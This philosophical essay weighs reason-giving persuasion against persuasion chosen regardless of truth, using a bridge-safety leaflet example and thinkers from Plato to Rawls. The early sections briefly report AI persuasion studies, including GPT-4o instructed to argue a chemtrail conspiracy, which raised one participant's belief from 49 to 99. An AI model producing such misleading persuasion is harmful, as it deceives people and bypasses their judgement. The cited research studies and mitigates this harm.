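# The ethics of writing to change beliefs: engaging a reader's reasoning versus persuading regardless of truth

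## What it means to write for belief change

Health services write leaflets about vaccines, lawyers write briefs, and campaigns write advertisements to get readers to believe something they did not believe before. The ethics of such writing concerns which methods a writer may use. A writer can give readers reasons to weigh against what they already believe, or can choose whatever wording changes their beliefs most, whether or not what it says is true. Philosophers have argued over the difference since Plato. More recently, researchers have begun to measure parts of it, often in experiments with AI systems, which can produce persuasive text in large quantities.

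### Persuasion and belief shift

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change what someone believes by means of words. A textbook chapter, University of Minnesota Libraries' *Persuasion*, gives the example of a student who walks through a lounge, sees someone asleep on a couch and decides to take a nap too. The sleeper changed the student's mind but didn't intend to, so this isn't persuasion. Under this definition, a leaflet that convinces no one is still persuasion, because an attempt can fail. Scholars disagree about whether persuasion has to succeed. Among the definitions Kline compares in *Persuasion*, O'Keefe's requires success, while Perloff's requires only that communicators try. Both also require that the audience have some freedom to refuse.

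The term "persuasion" here implies neither praise nor blame, though some writers reserve it for the respectable kind. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and distinguishes it from manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both. The wider usage suits ethics better, since a definition that admits only good persuasion answers the moral question before anyone has looked at a case. Simon's narrower sense can be called reason-giving persuasion, which works by showing readers considerations they can examine, weigh and reject. Manipulation is then, roughly, influence that is neither force nor reason-giving persuasion and that most people find objectionable. However, *Manipulation*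 (Todd, 2013) observes that philosophers who try to define it reach widely divergent conclusions.

Belief comes in degrees. In *Precise Credences*, the philosopher Titelbaum describes a summer's day on which he is more confident than not that he will go to his office tomorrow. He would put his confidence above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, yet he does not quite believe that he will go. Philosophers call such a number a credence. How credences relate to plain belief is an open problem. Defining belief as a credence above some threshold, say 95, can produce inconsistent beliefs, as in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Someone with a credence of 99 that each ticket will lose would believe of every ticket that it will lose, while being certain that one will win.

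A text can change a reader's mind considerably without convincing her, as when her confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 45%. Belief shift measures this change as the reader's confidence after reading minus her confidence before. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write it as μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>, where μ is confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and T is the last round of a conversation.

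In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) describe a participant who rated their belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 out of 100. After talking with GPT-4o, a language model the researchers had instructed to argue for the claim, the participant rated it 99. In a second conversation, the model rebutted the falsehoods from the first, and the rating fell to 10. The belief shifts, +50 and −89, are calculated the same way for the fabrication and the correction, regardless of whether chemtrails exist.

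Experimenters measure belief change in different ways, though both examples here rely on what people say they think. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked people how far they supported a policy claim, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after reading an argument for it. They warned that some participants may have exaggerated their shifts to seem persuadable. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, instead compared people's opinions after a persuasive conversation with those of a control group that had none, to avoid mistaking ordinary drift in opinion for persuasion.

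### Reasons and causes

A belief can have causes that are not reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates this with a case from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops his tea and scalds his leg, and so comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but is not part of his evidence for it.

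Most accounts of what it is to hold a belief for a reason still say that the reason must cause the belief in the right way, but it has proved hard to say what the right way is. Ru Ye proposes that the reason must cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. The man with the scalded leg does not think that Sylvia's presence supports any belief about his leg, so the proposal correctly implies that her presence is not his reason for the belief.

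Ye's proposal fits readers well. Suppose a woman reads that inspectors found a cracked girder in a bridge. She thinks cracked girders make bridges dangerous, so she has a reason to raise her confidence that the bridge is unsafe, and it rises from 30 to 40. Her neighbour's confidence also rises from 30 to 40, but the mere cause is that the heavy black lettering makes him uneasy, and he would never cite the lettering as evidence.

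Checking that a text contains good reasons does not show that those reasons change readers' minds. Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who works out a complicated and correct argument that his client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer understands the argument, but only his faith in fortune-telling cards is strong enough to make him believe its conclusion. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that his client is innocent. Readers, too, can be given an excellent argument but change their minds because of the photograph beside it.

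### The bridge

Suppose engineers inspect a town's old road bridge and report that it is unsafe, but most residents doubt them. Two writers set out to change the residents' minds.

One of them, the investigator, reads the engineers' report and then asks residents why they doubt it. They repeatedly answer that the bridge has carried lorries for ninety years without trouble, and that the council has long wanted an excuse for a new one. In a leaflet, the investigator replies that corrosion weakens steel for decades before anyone on the road notices, so ninety years without trouble are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The investigator adds that the engineers come from a firm that will not bid for the replacement. A resident who finds that last point weak can say why.

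The other writer, the tester, drafts many leaflets, shows each to a different sample of residents, asks how confident they are before and after reading it, and keeps the leaflet with the largest average belief shift. The tester is optimising a text, which means producing or selecting versions of it by their score on a chosen measure. Four of the drafts scored as follows.

| Leaflet | Average belief shift (points) | False claims |
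|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 1 |
| D | 12 | 3 |

D wins if the leaflets are judged only on belief shift. If the tester first throws out every leaflet with a false claim, only A and B remain, and B wins with 7 points, 5 fewer than D. A rule that allowed one false claim would also keep C.

Wei and colleagues formalise the same choice. Maximising μ<sub>T</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> alone corresponds to the tester without a ban. They define aligned persuasion as maximising the same quantity while keeping an alignment score, L, at or above a chosen floor, L<sub>0</sub>. This requirement is wider than a ban on falsehood, since the eleven strategies they class as misaligned include threats and impersonating authorities.

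D can win even if nobody in the town wants a false leaflet. The tester may have drafted it carelessly and made three errors without noticing, and D will still win if those errors happen to alarm people. The ban also has a limit, since it removes only false claims. B may have beaten A because it explains corrosion better or because its headline is red, and the table would look the same in either case.

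Real campaigns already work much as the tester does. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people during the American elections of 2018 and 2020. The experiments measured vote choice rather than belief. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.8 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. These effects are small, but advertisements 50% more persuasive than average were common, and that difference can matter in a close election. Popular theories about what makes an advertisement work, such as whether to attack the opponent, predicted very little. Features that correlated with success in the 2018 races for lower offices did not in 2020.

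That finding supports testing. If even professionals cannot predict which of two accurate leaflets will convince more people, there is nothing wrong with testing both. The practice becomes worrying when writers choose a text only by how many people it convinces.

### Two questions in one contrast

Whether a text gives reasons is a separate question from whether the writer would have written it had the claim been false. Describing the investigator as honest and giving reasons, and the tester as dishonest and giving none, conflates the two. A writer or process that would have produced the same claim even if it were false is truth-indifferent. Truth-indifferent writing may or may not give reasons, and the same is true of other writing, so there are four combinations.

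The investigator's leaflet is the honest argument because it gives reasons, and because the investigator would have written something else, or nothing, if the engineers had found the bridge sound.

A nurse who has read the report and believes it puts up a poster of a school bus dropping through the roadway into the river, which the engineers say could happen. She would not have made the poster if the bridge were sound, so she is not indifferent to the truth. Her graphic warning is accurate, but it gives a doubter nothing to check. It is less clear that it gives no reasons at all. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that emotion properly informs reasoning in many contexts, and anyone deciding whether to drive across should consider how much is at stake. The picture conveys those stakes, but it adds no evidence about how likely the bridge is to fall.

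The third combination is the skilled argument for hire. Suppose a construction company pays a writer to argue that a bridge is unsafe, and he would have argued that it was fine if the owners of the bridge café had offered more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007) describes a similar figure, a "clever arguer". There are two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond, and the arguer sells his services to whichever owner bids more. He writes his conclusion at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the lines above with signs that favour it and leaves out the others. The signs can be genuine. For example, the box may have a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds may be more likely to have one. His listeners then get real reasons for the conclusion, but he chose it because of the bidding.

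Leaflet D is the tuned falsehood, provided that the tester would have run the same contest if the bridge had been sound. Suppose the reason D gives is that an identical bridge in the next valley collapsed, when no such bridge did. A resident who trusts the leaflet can reason correctly from this false report. El-Sayed and colleagues count persuasion as rational when it supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An invented collapse is none of these, so D fails their standard, although a resident reading it may have no way to tell.

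D is also the clearest case of adversarial persuasion, in which the writer chooses words for their power to move the reader, whether or not the claim or its support is true. The hired writer also practises it if he would use a false reason as readily as a true one, even when all his reasons happen to be true.

Actual texts usually mix these approaches. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites well-established health benefits and shames the client about his body in the same conversation. A ban on false claims can also have mixed effects, depending on what it covers. If the tester has to check only the supporting statements, a one-sided leaflet against a sound bridge could still pass. If the ban also covers the headline claim that the bridge is unsafe, every leaflet against a sound bridge would break it, and the tester would have nothing to print. This wider ban makes the tester's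 process sensitive to the truth about the bridge, but it doesn't make the winning leaflet give reasons.

### The same leaflet twice

Suppose, finally, that the investigator's leaflet and the tester's leaflet B are identical, contain no false claims, and each shift belief by 7 points. Suppose also that this tester, who checks only the supporting statements, would have campaigned against the bridge even if it had been sound. Has the tester done anything the investigator has not?

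Someone who judges by the text has to say no, because a resident can weigh the point about corrosion equally well whoever printed it. *The Bottom Line* itself ends with a warning against dismissing arguments because of their source, with the example that if the cleverest arguer in the world says the sun is shining, it is still probably daytime.

The process behind a conclusion affects what a resident can infer from it. Suppose the investigator would conclude "unsafe" 90 times in 100 if the bridge were unsafe, and 10 times in 100 if it were sound. The tester would print "unsafe" either way. A resident who starts out thinking the bridge is 50% likely to be unsafe should move to 90% if she hears only the investigator's conclusion, but stay at 50% if she hears only the tester's. Reading the reasons gives her more evidence, but she still has to consider what the writer left out. *What Evidence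 Filtered Evidence?*, a companion to Yudkowsky's essay, discusses an arguer who may make only true statements but does not tell everything he knows. If the investigator's leaflet mentions no favourable inspection, there probably was none, but she can infer much less from the same omission in the tester's leaflet.

Motive is another candidate, and it does not always match process. The tester may worry about the school bus and run the samples because lives depend on the result. The investigator may do careful work for a salary without caring who drives across. Any ethical difference between the two identical leaflets has to come from how the writers arrived at them or from what they wanted. If there is no difference, the only thing wrong with the tester's method is that it might have picked D.

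## Plato, Aristotle and Kant on persuasion and truth

Philosophers have tried to distinguish someone like the investigator from someone like the tester by the writer's knowledge, aims, character or methods. Most of them had speeches in courts and assemblies in mind, but their arguments apply to leaflets with little change.

### Knowledge

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of public speaking, defines his art, rhetoric, as the ability to persuade judges, councillors and citizens in the Assembly (452e; scholars cite Plato and Aristotle by the page numbers of old standard editions). Socrates replies that other arts persuade too, since an arithmetic teacher persuades pupils about odd and even numbers. He then gets Gorgias to agree that learning differs from believing, because there are false beliefs but no false knowledge. Persuasion can lead to either, so it must have two forms,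 one that produces knowledge and one that produces belief without knowledge (454e). Gorgias concedes that courtroom speeches produce only belief, and Socrates adds that a speaker could hardly teach a crowd about such important matters in so short a time (455a).

Gorgias is proud of this power. He has often gone with his brother, a doctor, to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them after the doctor failed (456b). He says an orator would also beat a doctor if they competed before an assembly for the post of physician. Socrates points out that this could happen only before people who know no medicine. The orator knows none either, and needs only "some device of persuasion" that makes him seem to them to know more than the doctor (459b–c).

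Gorgias's two examples differ more than he supposes. At the bedside, the doctor has already worked out what the patient needs, and Gorgias only persuades the patient to accept it. In the assembly, he takes the doctor's place. A writer who puts the engineers' findings about the bridge into words that residents will accept is like Gorgias at the bedside, while the hired writer, who would have defended the bridge if the café owners had paid more, is like Gorgias in the assembly.

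Socrates then denies that rhetoric is an art. He calls it a knack for giving pleasure and a branch of flattery, and says that it is to justice what cookery is to medicine (462c–465c). If a cook and a doctor had to compete to convince children that they understood healthy food, he says, the doctor would starve (464d–e). Flatterers aim at what is pleasant instead of what is best, and they cannot explain why their methods work (465a). The second charge fits the tester, who knows which leaflet scored best but may not know why. The first fits less well, because D works by frightening people, but the tester still uses whatever gets the response.

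If writing must produce knowledge rather than mere belief, however, the investigator fails too. A resident who spends five minutes reading about corrosion still can't assess a girder herself, and is taking the engineers' word for it with some supporting reasons. Health leaflets and newspaper reports would fail in the same way, so this standard can't tell good public writing from bad. The objection does not affect the more modest requirement that the writer should know the subject or consult someone who does.

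Plato's *Phaedrus*, which he wrote ten years or more after *Gorgias*, builds on that requirement. Phaedrus, a young admirer of speeches, has heard that an orator need not know what is really just, only what will seem just to the crowd (260a). Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Socrates knows Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then make a fine speech urging him to buy a donkey for the war, calling it a horse and praising its military uses. The speech would be ridiculous, but an orator who confuses good and evil in the same way does a city serious harm (260b–d).

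Socrates next argues that even a deceiver needs to know the truth. People notice a large jump, so a deceiver has to lead them from one thing to its opposite by small steps, each between things that resemble each other. To choose the steps, he must know how alike the things really are, which requires knowing the truth about them (261e–262b).

Socrates uses the same argument against Tisias, an early writer on rhetoric, who advised speakers to argue for what is probable and ignore what happened. In Tisias's example, a weak but brave man assaults a strong coward and steals his cloak. Tisias says that neither should tell the truth in court. The coward should say that there were several attackers, and the weak man should ask how someone his size could have assaulted someone that big (273b–c). Socrates answers that the probable convinces people because it resembles the truth, so whoever knows the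 truth will be best at finding what is probable (273d).

The tester is a counterexample because someone who knows nothing about bridges can draft dozens of leaflets full of errors and test them on a sample of residents to find out which errors people believe. Socrates would say that this isn't an art, and he may be right, but the residents would still be misled.

He also describes what a real art of speaking would be, with medicine as the model. A doctor must understand the body before prescribing, and a speaker must understand the soul (270b). The speaker must first describe the soul, saying whether it has one form or many, and then explain how it acts and what acts on it. Finally, the speaker must classify souls and speeches, match them, and explain why one kind of speech convinces one kind of soul but not another (271a–b). In practice, the speaker must also recognise which kind of person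 is listening and know when to keep quiet (271d–272a). Near the end, Socrates concludes that the speaker must know the truth about the subject, and must offer simple speeches to simple souls and complex ones to complex souls (277b–c).

In *Gorgias*, fitting a speech to its audience looked like the cook's trick of pleasing people whether or not it is good for them. In the *Phaedrus* it becomes legitimate because the speaker adapts only the explanation to the audience and bases the recommendation on the facts. A doctor similarly gives a child and an adult different doses but doesn't let either choose the diagnosis. The investigator did much the same by asking residents why they doubted the report and then answering their point about ninety years of lorries. Retired steelworkers would have needed a different leaflet with the same conclusion. The tester's leaflets also fit their readers, perhaps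 better, but in D the tester has changed the facts to suit the readers.

George Kennedy, who translated Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, calls Plato's ideal highly unrealistic for public speaking, since a crowd contains many kinds of soul. The ideal is even less realistic for leaflets. Socrates himself complains that written words, like figures in a painting, can't answer questions, and that they reach unsuitable readers as readily as suitable ones (275d–e).

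A skilled liar poses a more serious problem, because he can meet both of Plato's requirements. Someone who knew the bridge was sound and understood the residents thoroughly would be better at convincing them that it was about to fall. Plato can exclude this person only by adding a requirement about the speaker's aim. The good orator in the *Gorgias* tries to bring justice into the citizens' souls (504e), and the sensible speaker in the *Phaedrus* tries to please the gods (273e–274a).

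### Purpose

Aristotle, who taught rhetoric in Plato's school, defines it in *On Rhetoric* as an ability "to see the available means of persuasion" in each case (1355b). The definition doesn't include an aim, since someone can see these means without using them. It doesn't require success either, since a doctor can give good treatment to a patient who will never recover, and a speaker can do everything well and lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that the art itself is neutral between true and false, and between just and unjust. Aristotle answers the complaint that people can do great harm with rhetoric by saying that the same is true of strength, health, wealth, generalship and every other good thing except virtue (1355b). Gorgias had made a similar argument that boxing teachers are not to blame if a pupil hits his father (456d–457c).

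Aristotle also thinks a speaker should be able to argue either side of a question, though not actually persuade people of both, "for one should not persuade what is debased" (1355a). Practising both sides shows the speaker how matters really stand and prepares them to answer someone who argues unfairly. An investigator who drafted the best possible leaflet in defence of the bridge would have to consider that it has carried lorries for ninety years, and would find out whether the point about corrosion answers that. If the evidence favoured the defence, the investigator would have to think again.

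Aristotle also answers the demand that speakers have knowledge. Some audiences will not learn even from a speaker with the most exact knowledge, so the speaker has to begin from beliefs the audience already holds. He thinks truth is naturally stronger than falsehood but can still lose if its advocates are incompetent, in which case they deserve the blame.

Aristotle also appeals to purpose when he says that deliberate choice, rather than ability, makes someone a sophist, a debater who uses specious arguments (1355b). An honest debater has to recognise the same fallacies to expose them. Greek had separate words for honest and dishonest debaters, but Aristotle observes that a public speaker of either kind was called a *rhetor*. Both the investigator and the tester might realise that a story about a collapse in the next valley would alarm people. On Aristotle's account, realising this is part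 of rhetorical skill, and only someone who chooses to print the story behaves like a sophist.

Kennedy notes that the warning against persuading people of what is debased appears only in a parenthesis, and that Aristotle does not repeat it where he gives practical advice. The line Aristotle draws also misses cases in which nobody chooses the fallacy. A careless tester who prints D without noticing its errors hasn't knowingly chosen a specious argument, but residents receive the same leaflet a sophist would have given them. Aristotle could still object to the tester's decision to print whatever scores best, but only by counting a choice of procedure as a choice of arguments. He would find it harder to object to the hired writer. If every sign the writer cites is genuine, his arguments aren't specious, whatever he would have written for the café owners.

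Augustine, who taught rhetoric before he became a bishop, likewise blamed the people who misuse eloquence, since its rules can serve either truth or falsehood (*On Christian Doctrine* II.36). Later in the book he argues that if liars know how to be brief, clear and plausible, and how to frighten and rouse their hearers, the defenders of truth should have the same skills, rather than tell the truth so tediously that nobody wants to listen (IV.2.3).

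On this view, an investigator who prints leaflet A when B is just as accurate fails the residents. Augustine would probably have welcomed the nurse's poster of the falling bus too. He would not have accepted D, because elsewhere he condemned all lying, even for a good cause.

Anyone who sincerely believes they are defending the truth can use Augustine's argument, even if they are wrong. Suppose a retired builder mistakenly thinks the bridge is sound and follows Augustine's advice. Residents now have two rousing leaflets, and the better writer wins to the extent that readers respond to the emotion. Augustine lists clarity alongside the power to frighten, but only clarity favours the side with the evidence, because readers can more easily see which case is right when both are stated clearly.

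### Character

Three centuries before Augustine, the Roman teacher Quintilian made good character part of the definition of an orator. In *Institutio Oratoria* he adopts Cato's description of the orator as "a good man, skilled in speaking" (12.1.1), and adds that a bad man cannot be an orator. He argues that bad people are fools, since they choose vice along with its penalties, and that a fool will never master eloquence. He also argues that greedy and envious people have no peace of mind for study, and that insincerity shows, because even the most eloquent speaker stumbles when his words contradict his thoughts (12.1.29).

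Quintilian considers the counterexample of a bad man of the highest eloquence. He would refuse to call such a person an orator, just as he would refuse to call a man brave merely for being ready with his fists (12.1.23). This makes his claim that only a good man can be an orator true by definition, but a bad man could still win cases through eloquence.

Quintilian thinks that a good man may sometimes have sound reasons to hide the truth from a judge (12.1.36). Even the sternest Stoics, he says, allow that a good man will sometimes lie. People tell countless lies to sick children for their own good, and lying to turn an assassin away from his victim is far more justified (12.1.38–39). In court, the orator may use falsehood to defend a man who plotted against a tyrant. If a judge is likely to condemn an act that was right, the orator may try to convince him that it never happened. He may also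 seek the acquittal of a guilty man who will reform, or of a guilty general whom the state needs in a war (12.1.40–43). Quintilian expects such cases to be uncommon, and does not think that loyalty to a father or a friend always justifies deception.

In an earlier book, Quintilian says that the orator deceives others but not himself (2.17.19–21). He compares the orator to Hannibal, who tied brushwood to the horns of oxen, set it alight and drove the animals across the mountains at night so that the Romans would think he was retreating. Hannibal himself knew where his army was. Quintilian's other example is Cicero, who boasted of having thrown dust in the eyes of a jury.

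A version of the bridge case closely resembles the case of the judge who would condemn a right act. Suppose the residents have read the accurate leaflet and still don't believe it, the school bus crosses the bridge every morning, and the investigator is a decent person who knows that D would stop the crossings. By Quintilian's reasoning, the investigator may print D, but a tester motivated by money may not. The residents would read the same false report about the next valley in both cases. They can't inspect the writer's motives, and a leaflet lacks the hesitation in speech that might reveal a speaker's insincerity. The permission also depends on the good person's judgement, since a decent investigator who had misread the engineers' report would print D with a clear conscience.

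### Method

A rule about methods is easier for readers to apply, since they can often check it against the text. Aristotle proposes one in the opening chapter of *On Rhetoric*, where he complains that earlier handbooks taught speakers to rouse pity and anger, which have nothing to do with the facts of a case. He says it is wrong to warp jurors by leading them into anger, envy or pity, because that is like making a ruler crooked before using it (1354a). An angry juror may misjudge sound evidence as well as weak, just as a crooked ruler gets every length wrong. Aristotle approves of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that tried homicides, for forbidding speakers to stray from the subject. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's interpretation, he sets a minimal standard, that jurors should judge the question before them and not just surrender to one of the parties.

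But in the next chapter Aristotle counts rousing the hearers' emotions among the three means of persuasion that belong to the art of rhetoric, along with argument and the character the speaker displays (1356a). Scholars have long tried to reconcile the two chapters. Kennedy favours the view that the first describes rhetoric in an ideal state with good laws, and the second describes rhetoric as Greeks practised it. Others think Aristotle allows emotion as a support for argument, or only where the emotion itself provides a good ground for judgement. On this last reading, the nurse's poster might be acceptable, since fear is a fitting response to a bus on a failing bridge, but a leaflet that stirred up envy of the café owners' profits would not be.

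John Locke allowed much less. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he accepts ornament in writing meant to please, but wants only order and clearness in writing meant to inform. The rest of rhetoric, including every figurative use of words, serves to "insinuate wrong ideas, move the passions, and thereby mislead the judgment" (III.10.34). Locke's test is thus one of style, so he would accept the investigator's paragraph on corrosion and presumably reject the poster.

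Locke's rule about style would also allow much of leaflet D. He would condemn "An identical bridge in the next valley collapsed" for being false, but the rule allows it because it is orderly, clear and literal. The rule also forbids some good explanations. If the investigator writes that rust hollows out a girder as decay hollows out a tooth, a resident with no engineering can see how something may look sound and still be weak. Locke himself uses a figure of speech in the same passage, where he says that eloquence, like the fair sex, is too beautiful for anyone to get away with speaking against it.

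In section 53 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguishes eloquence, which he admires, from the art of persuasion, which wins people over "before they have weighed the matter" and so keeps them from judging freely. He admits in a footnote that he has always felt some disapproval when reading even the best speeches of Roman advocates, members of parliament or preachers. He says orators move people like machines to a judgement that must lose all its weight on calm reflection. He thinks exploiting human weaknesses for one's own purposes deserves no respect, however good those purposes are. In Kant's ethics, people should do what is right because it is right, and an audience won over by an orator may be acting for some other reason.

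Kant therefore disagrees with Quintilian, though he quotes the same formula about the good man skilled in speaking. Kant's good man has a clear view of the facts, a command of language, a fertile imagination and a lively sympathy for what is good, but uses no art. Kant thinks a clear idea with lively illustrations has enough influence by itself, without "the machinery of persuasion".

Scholars dispute how much this rules out. Leeten (2019), in *Kant and the Problem of "True Eloquence"*, argues that Kant's target was the rhetoric taught in German schools and universities, which followed Johann Christoph Gottsched's textbooks. Gottsched had distinguished true eloquence, which relies on valid reasons, from false eloquence, which relies on illusory ones. According to Leeten, Kant rejected both because he believed any system of rhetorical rules makes speech mechanical. But Scott Stroud finds in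 Kant's work a non-manipulative rhetoric that educates people. If Stroud is right, Kant might have let the tester print leaflet B, provided it leaves residents free to judge. On Leeten's reading, the tester goes wrong by using a technique on them at all, even when it selects the investigator's exact words.

Kant's remark about calm reflection also suggests a test that the scores cannot provide, which is whether a reader would keep her new belief after thinking it over. A resident who found out that leaflet B's red headline had raised her confidence would want to lower it again, but if the explanation of corrosion had raised it, she could reflect and keep her new view. Leaflet D fails once somebody telephones the next valley to check. The poster is less clear, because it is one of Kant's lively illustrations when it appears beside a plain statement of what the engineers found, but on its own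 it is closer to what he condemns.

Kant offers little support for his confidence in plain speech. If leaflet B convinces too few residents to keep the bus off the bridge, Kant would have the investigator accept that, which again raises Augustine's question about unarmed truth. It is also hard to say what counts as playing on a weakness. Many readers are impatient and stop after the first line. A writer who therefore puts the danger in that line takes advantage of their impatience, but nobody who thought it over calmly would stop believing in the danger because of this.

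## Arguing from the audience's own beliefs

Aristotle advised speakers to begin from beliefs their audience already holds. A writer can do this by finding out what readers accept, then showing that the conclusion follows from it or that their objection fails by their own standards. This is an argument from concessions, and the writer may not accept its premises.

Suppose that two years ago the residents near the old bridge closed their chapel's gallery, which had stood for a century without trouble, because a builder found rust in its iron beams. If the investigator reminds them of this in the leaflet, they can't easily keep dismissing the engineers on the grounds that the bridge has carried lorries for ninety years. They have already refused to trust old ironwork merely because it had held so far, so the investigator doesn't need to tell them anything new about rust.

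Arguments of this kind leave readers to choose which belief to revise. If a conclusion follows from a premise, a reader should be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. A resident who is 80% confident of the premise but only 30% confident of the conclusion has to raise her confidence in the conclusion to 80%, lower her confidence in the premise to 30%, or settle on a figure in between for both. She might lower her confidence in the premise and decide that closing the gallery was a mistake. A tester who asked her only about the bridge would not learn that the leaflet had changed her mind about the gallery.

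The more uncertain premises an argument has, the less strongly it commits a reader to the conclusion. If she is 90% confident of one premise and 80% confident of another, and the conclusion follows from the two together, she should be at least 70% confident of it, because the chances of error add up to at most 30%. With ten premises at 90% each, that minimum falls to zero.

Readers are also more likely to give up the premise if they dread the conclusion. The forum post *How to Not Lose an Argument* observes that many clever people win arguments on points without changing anyone's mind, and gives the example of someone who thinks morality is impossible without God and so has a strong motive to reject atheism whatever the evidence. A writer therefore has to find out what else readers think would follow if they changed their minds. If residents assume that closing the bridge would end their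 bus service, the investigator should tell them that the buses will be diverted.

### Locke's four kinds of argument

Locke listed four kinds of argument that people use to win agreement or silence opposition (*Essay* IV.17.19–22). To argue *ad verecundiam* ("to modesty") is to cite eminent people so that it seems arrogant to disagree. To argue *ad ignorantiam* ("to ignorance") is to demand that opponents accept the proof on offer or produce a better one. To argue *ad hominem* ("to the person") is "to press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". To argue *ad judicium* ("to judgement") is to use proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

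Today *ad hominem* usually means attacking a person instead of answering their argument. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, traces the older sense back to Aristotle, who distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. Galileo used the phrase for deriving an unwelcome conclusion from premises that his opponent accepted and he did not. The modern sense entered logic textbooks only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

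Locke thought that only the argument to judgement "brings true instruction with it". You are not right just because I am too modest to contradict you, too ignorant to offer a better proof, or have been shown to be mistaken. Discovering my mistake may make me readier to receive the truth, but the truth itself has to come from proofs and "light arising from the nature of things themselves".

Locke is right about how little a concession proves by itself. In *Elements of Logic*, first published in 1826, Richard Whately explained that an argument *ad hominem* proves only that a particular person is bound to admit something, given his principles or his conduct. In Whately's example, critics accuse a sportsman of barbarity for killing hares and trout for amusement, and he asks why they eat meat. His question doesn't prove that hunting is harmless, but the critics now have to explain how killing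 for food differs from killing for sport. The residents could likewise look for a difference between the gallery and the bridge. As Hitchcock says, the mistake is to present a conclusion that binds one person as though it were proved to everybody.

However, the same argument can be both *ad hominem* and *ad judicium*. Rusted iron really is dangerous, and the residents had good evidence of that when they closed the gallery. They learn something about the bridge because they are reasoning from something they know. If they had closed the gallery because of a dream, they would learn from the same reasoning only that they were being inconsistent.

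### Johnstone's thesis

The American philosopher Henry Johnstone valued this kind of argument far more than Locke did. Crosswhite, in *Con Amore*, dates the idea to a 1952 article in which Johnstone concluded that neither logic nor observation can settle philosophical controversies. By the end of that decade, Johnstone held that all valid philosophical arguments are *ad hominem*. Finocchiaro, in *Valid Ad Hominem Arguments in Philosophy*, explains that by "valid" Johnstone meant that an argument establishes its conclusion, and by "ad hominem" that it criticises a position in terms of that position's own presuppositions.

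One of Johnstone's examples is Norman Malcolm, who held that only ordinary language is correct in philosophy. Pointing out that Plato and Kant used words in extraordinary ways does not refute him, because he would say they used them incorrectly. But Malcolm also uses the phrase "ordinary language" to cover the technical talk of physicists, which nobody ordinarily calls ordinary. By his own standard he has stated his view incorrectly, so he has to revise it.

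Johnstone generalised because he thought nobody can understand a philosophical claim apart from the arguments for and against it. Unlike a scientific claim, it has no independent facts a critic can appeal to, so the critic can use only what the opponent already believes.

Warren Hockenos objected that if a critic establishes an inconsistency, the inconsistency is itself a fact, so the argument is about the facts after all. Johnstone modified his view over the years in response. He also replied that opponents may disagree about what counts as inconsistent, so the critic must also use the opponent's own standard of consistency.

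Finocchiaro thinks the thesis fails for constructive arguments, such as those for free will or the existence of God. Johnstone answered that these are disguised criticisms of rival views. For example, he thought John Stuart Mill was attacking Kant when he argued that happiness is desirable because people desire it. Finocchiaro points out that even if he was, Mill argued from his own premises, not Kant's. He concludes that Johnstone is probably right about philosophical criticism, but not about philosophical argument in general.

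The same limit applies to leaflets. Suppose many residents believe that the council never tells the truth, while the investigator thinks it is fairly honest. The investigator can legitimately point out that the council certified the bridge every year until last spring, and that people who distrust everything it says can't count those certificates in the bridge's favour. But it would be a bad argument to add that the bridge must be unsafe because the council used to call it safe. Residents who reason from a belief the investigator thinks is false can discover that one of their reasons fails, but they can't learn anything about the condition of the girders that way.

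### Reasoning from conjecture

The political philosopher John Rawls gave arguments from what the audience already accepts a place in democratic politics. He thought citizens should justify the use of state power with public reasons. *Motive Matters* (Neblo, 2014) describes these as reasons one can reasonably expect everyone to recognise as having some force. On this view, a Catholic who opposes abortion should not cite the pope, but may appeal to the value of human life.

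Some citizens will see no reason to accept this restraint, since their religion matters more to them than public reason does. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), Rawls suggests reasoning from conjecture. We argue from what we believe, or guess, are other people's basic doctrines, and try to show them that they can accept a reasonable political view after all. For example, if a Muslim thinks Islamic law rules out equal citizenship, a secular citizen might cite Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Muslim legal scholar. He argues that the more egalitarian teachings of the Prophet's years in Mecca should now take precedence over the later rules from Medina.

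Rawls requires conjecture to be sincere, so we must explain our intentions openly and say that "we do not assert the premises from which we argue". In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, Schwartzman (2012) develops the idea of conjecture and defends it against objections about insincerity, cultural imperialism and the authority of people who interpret doctrines they do not hold.

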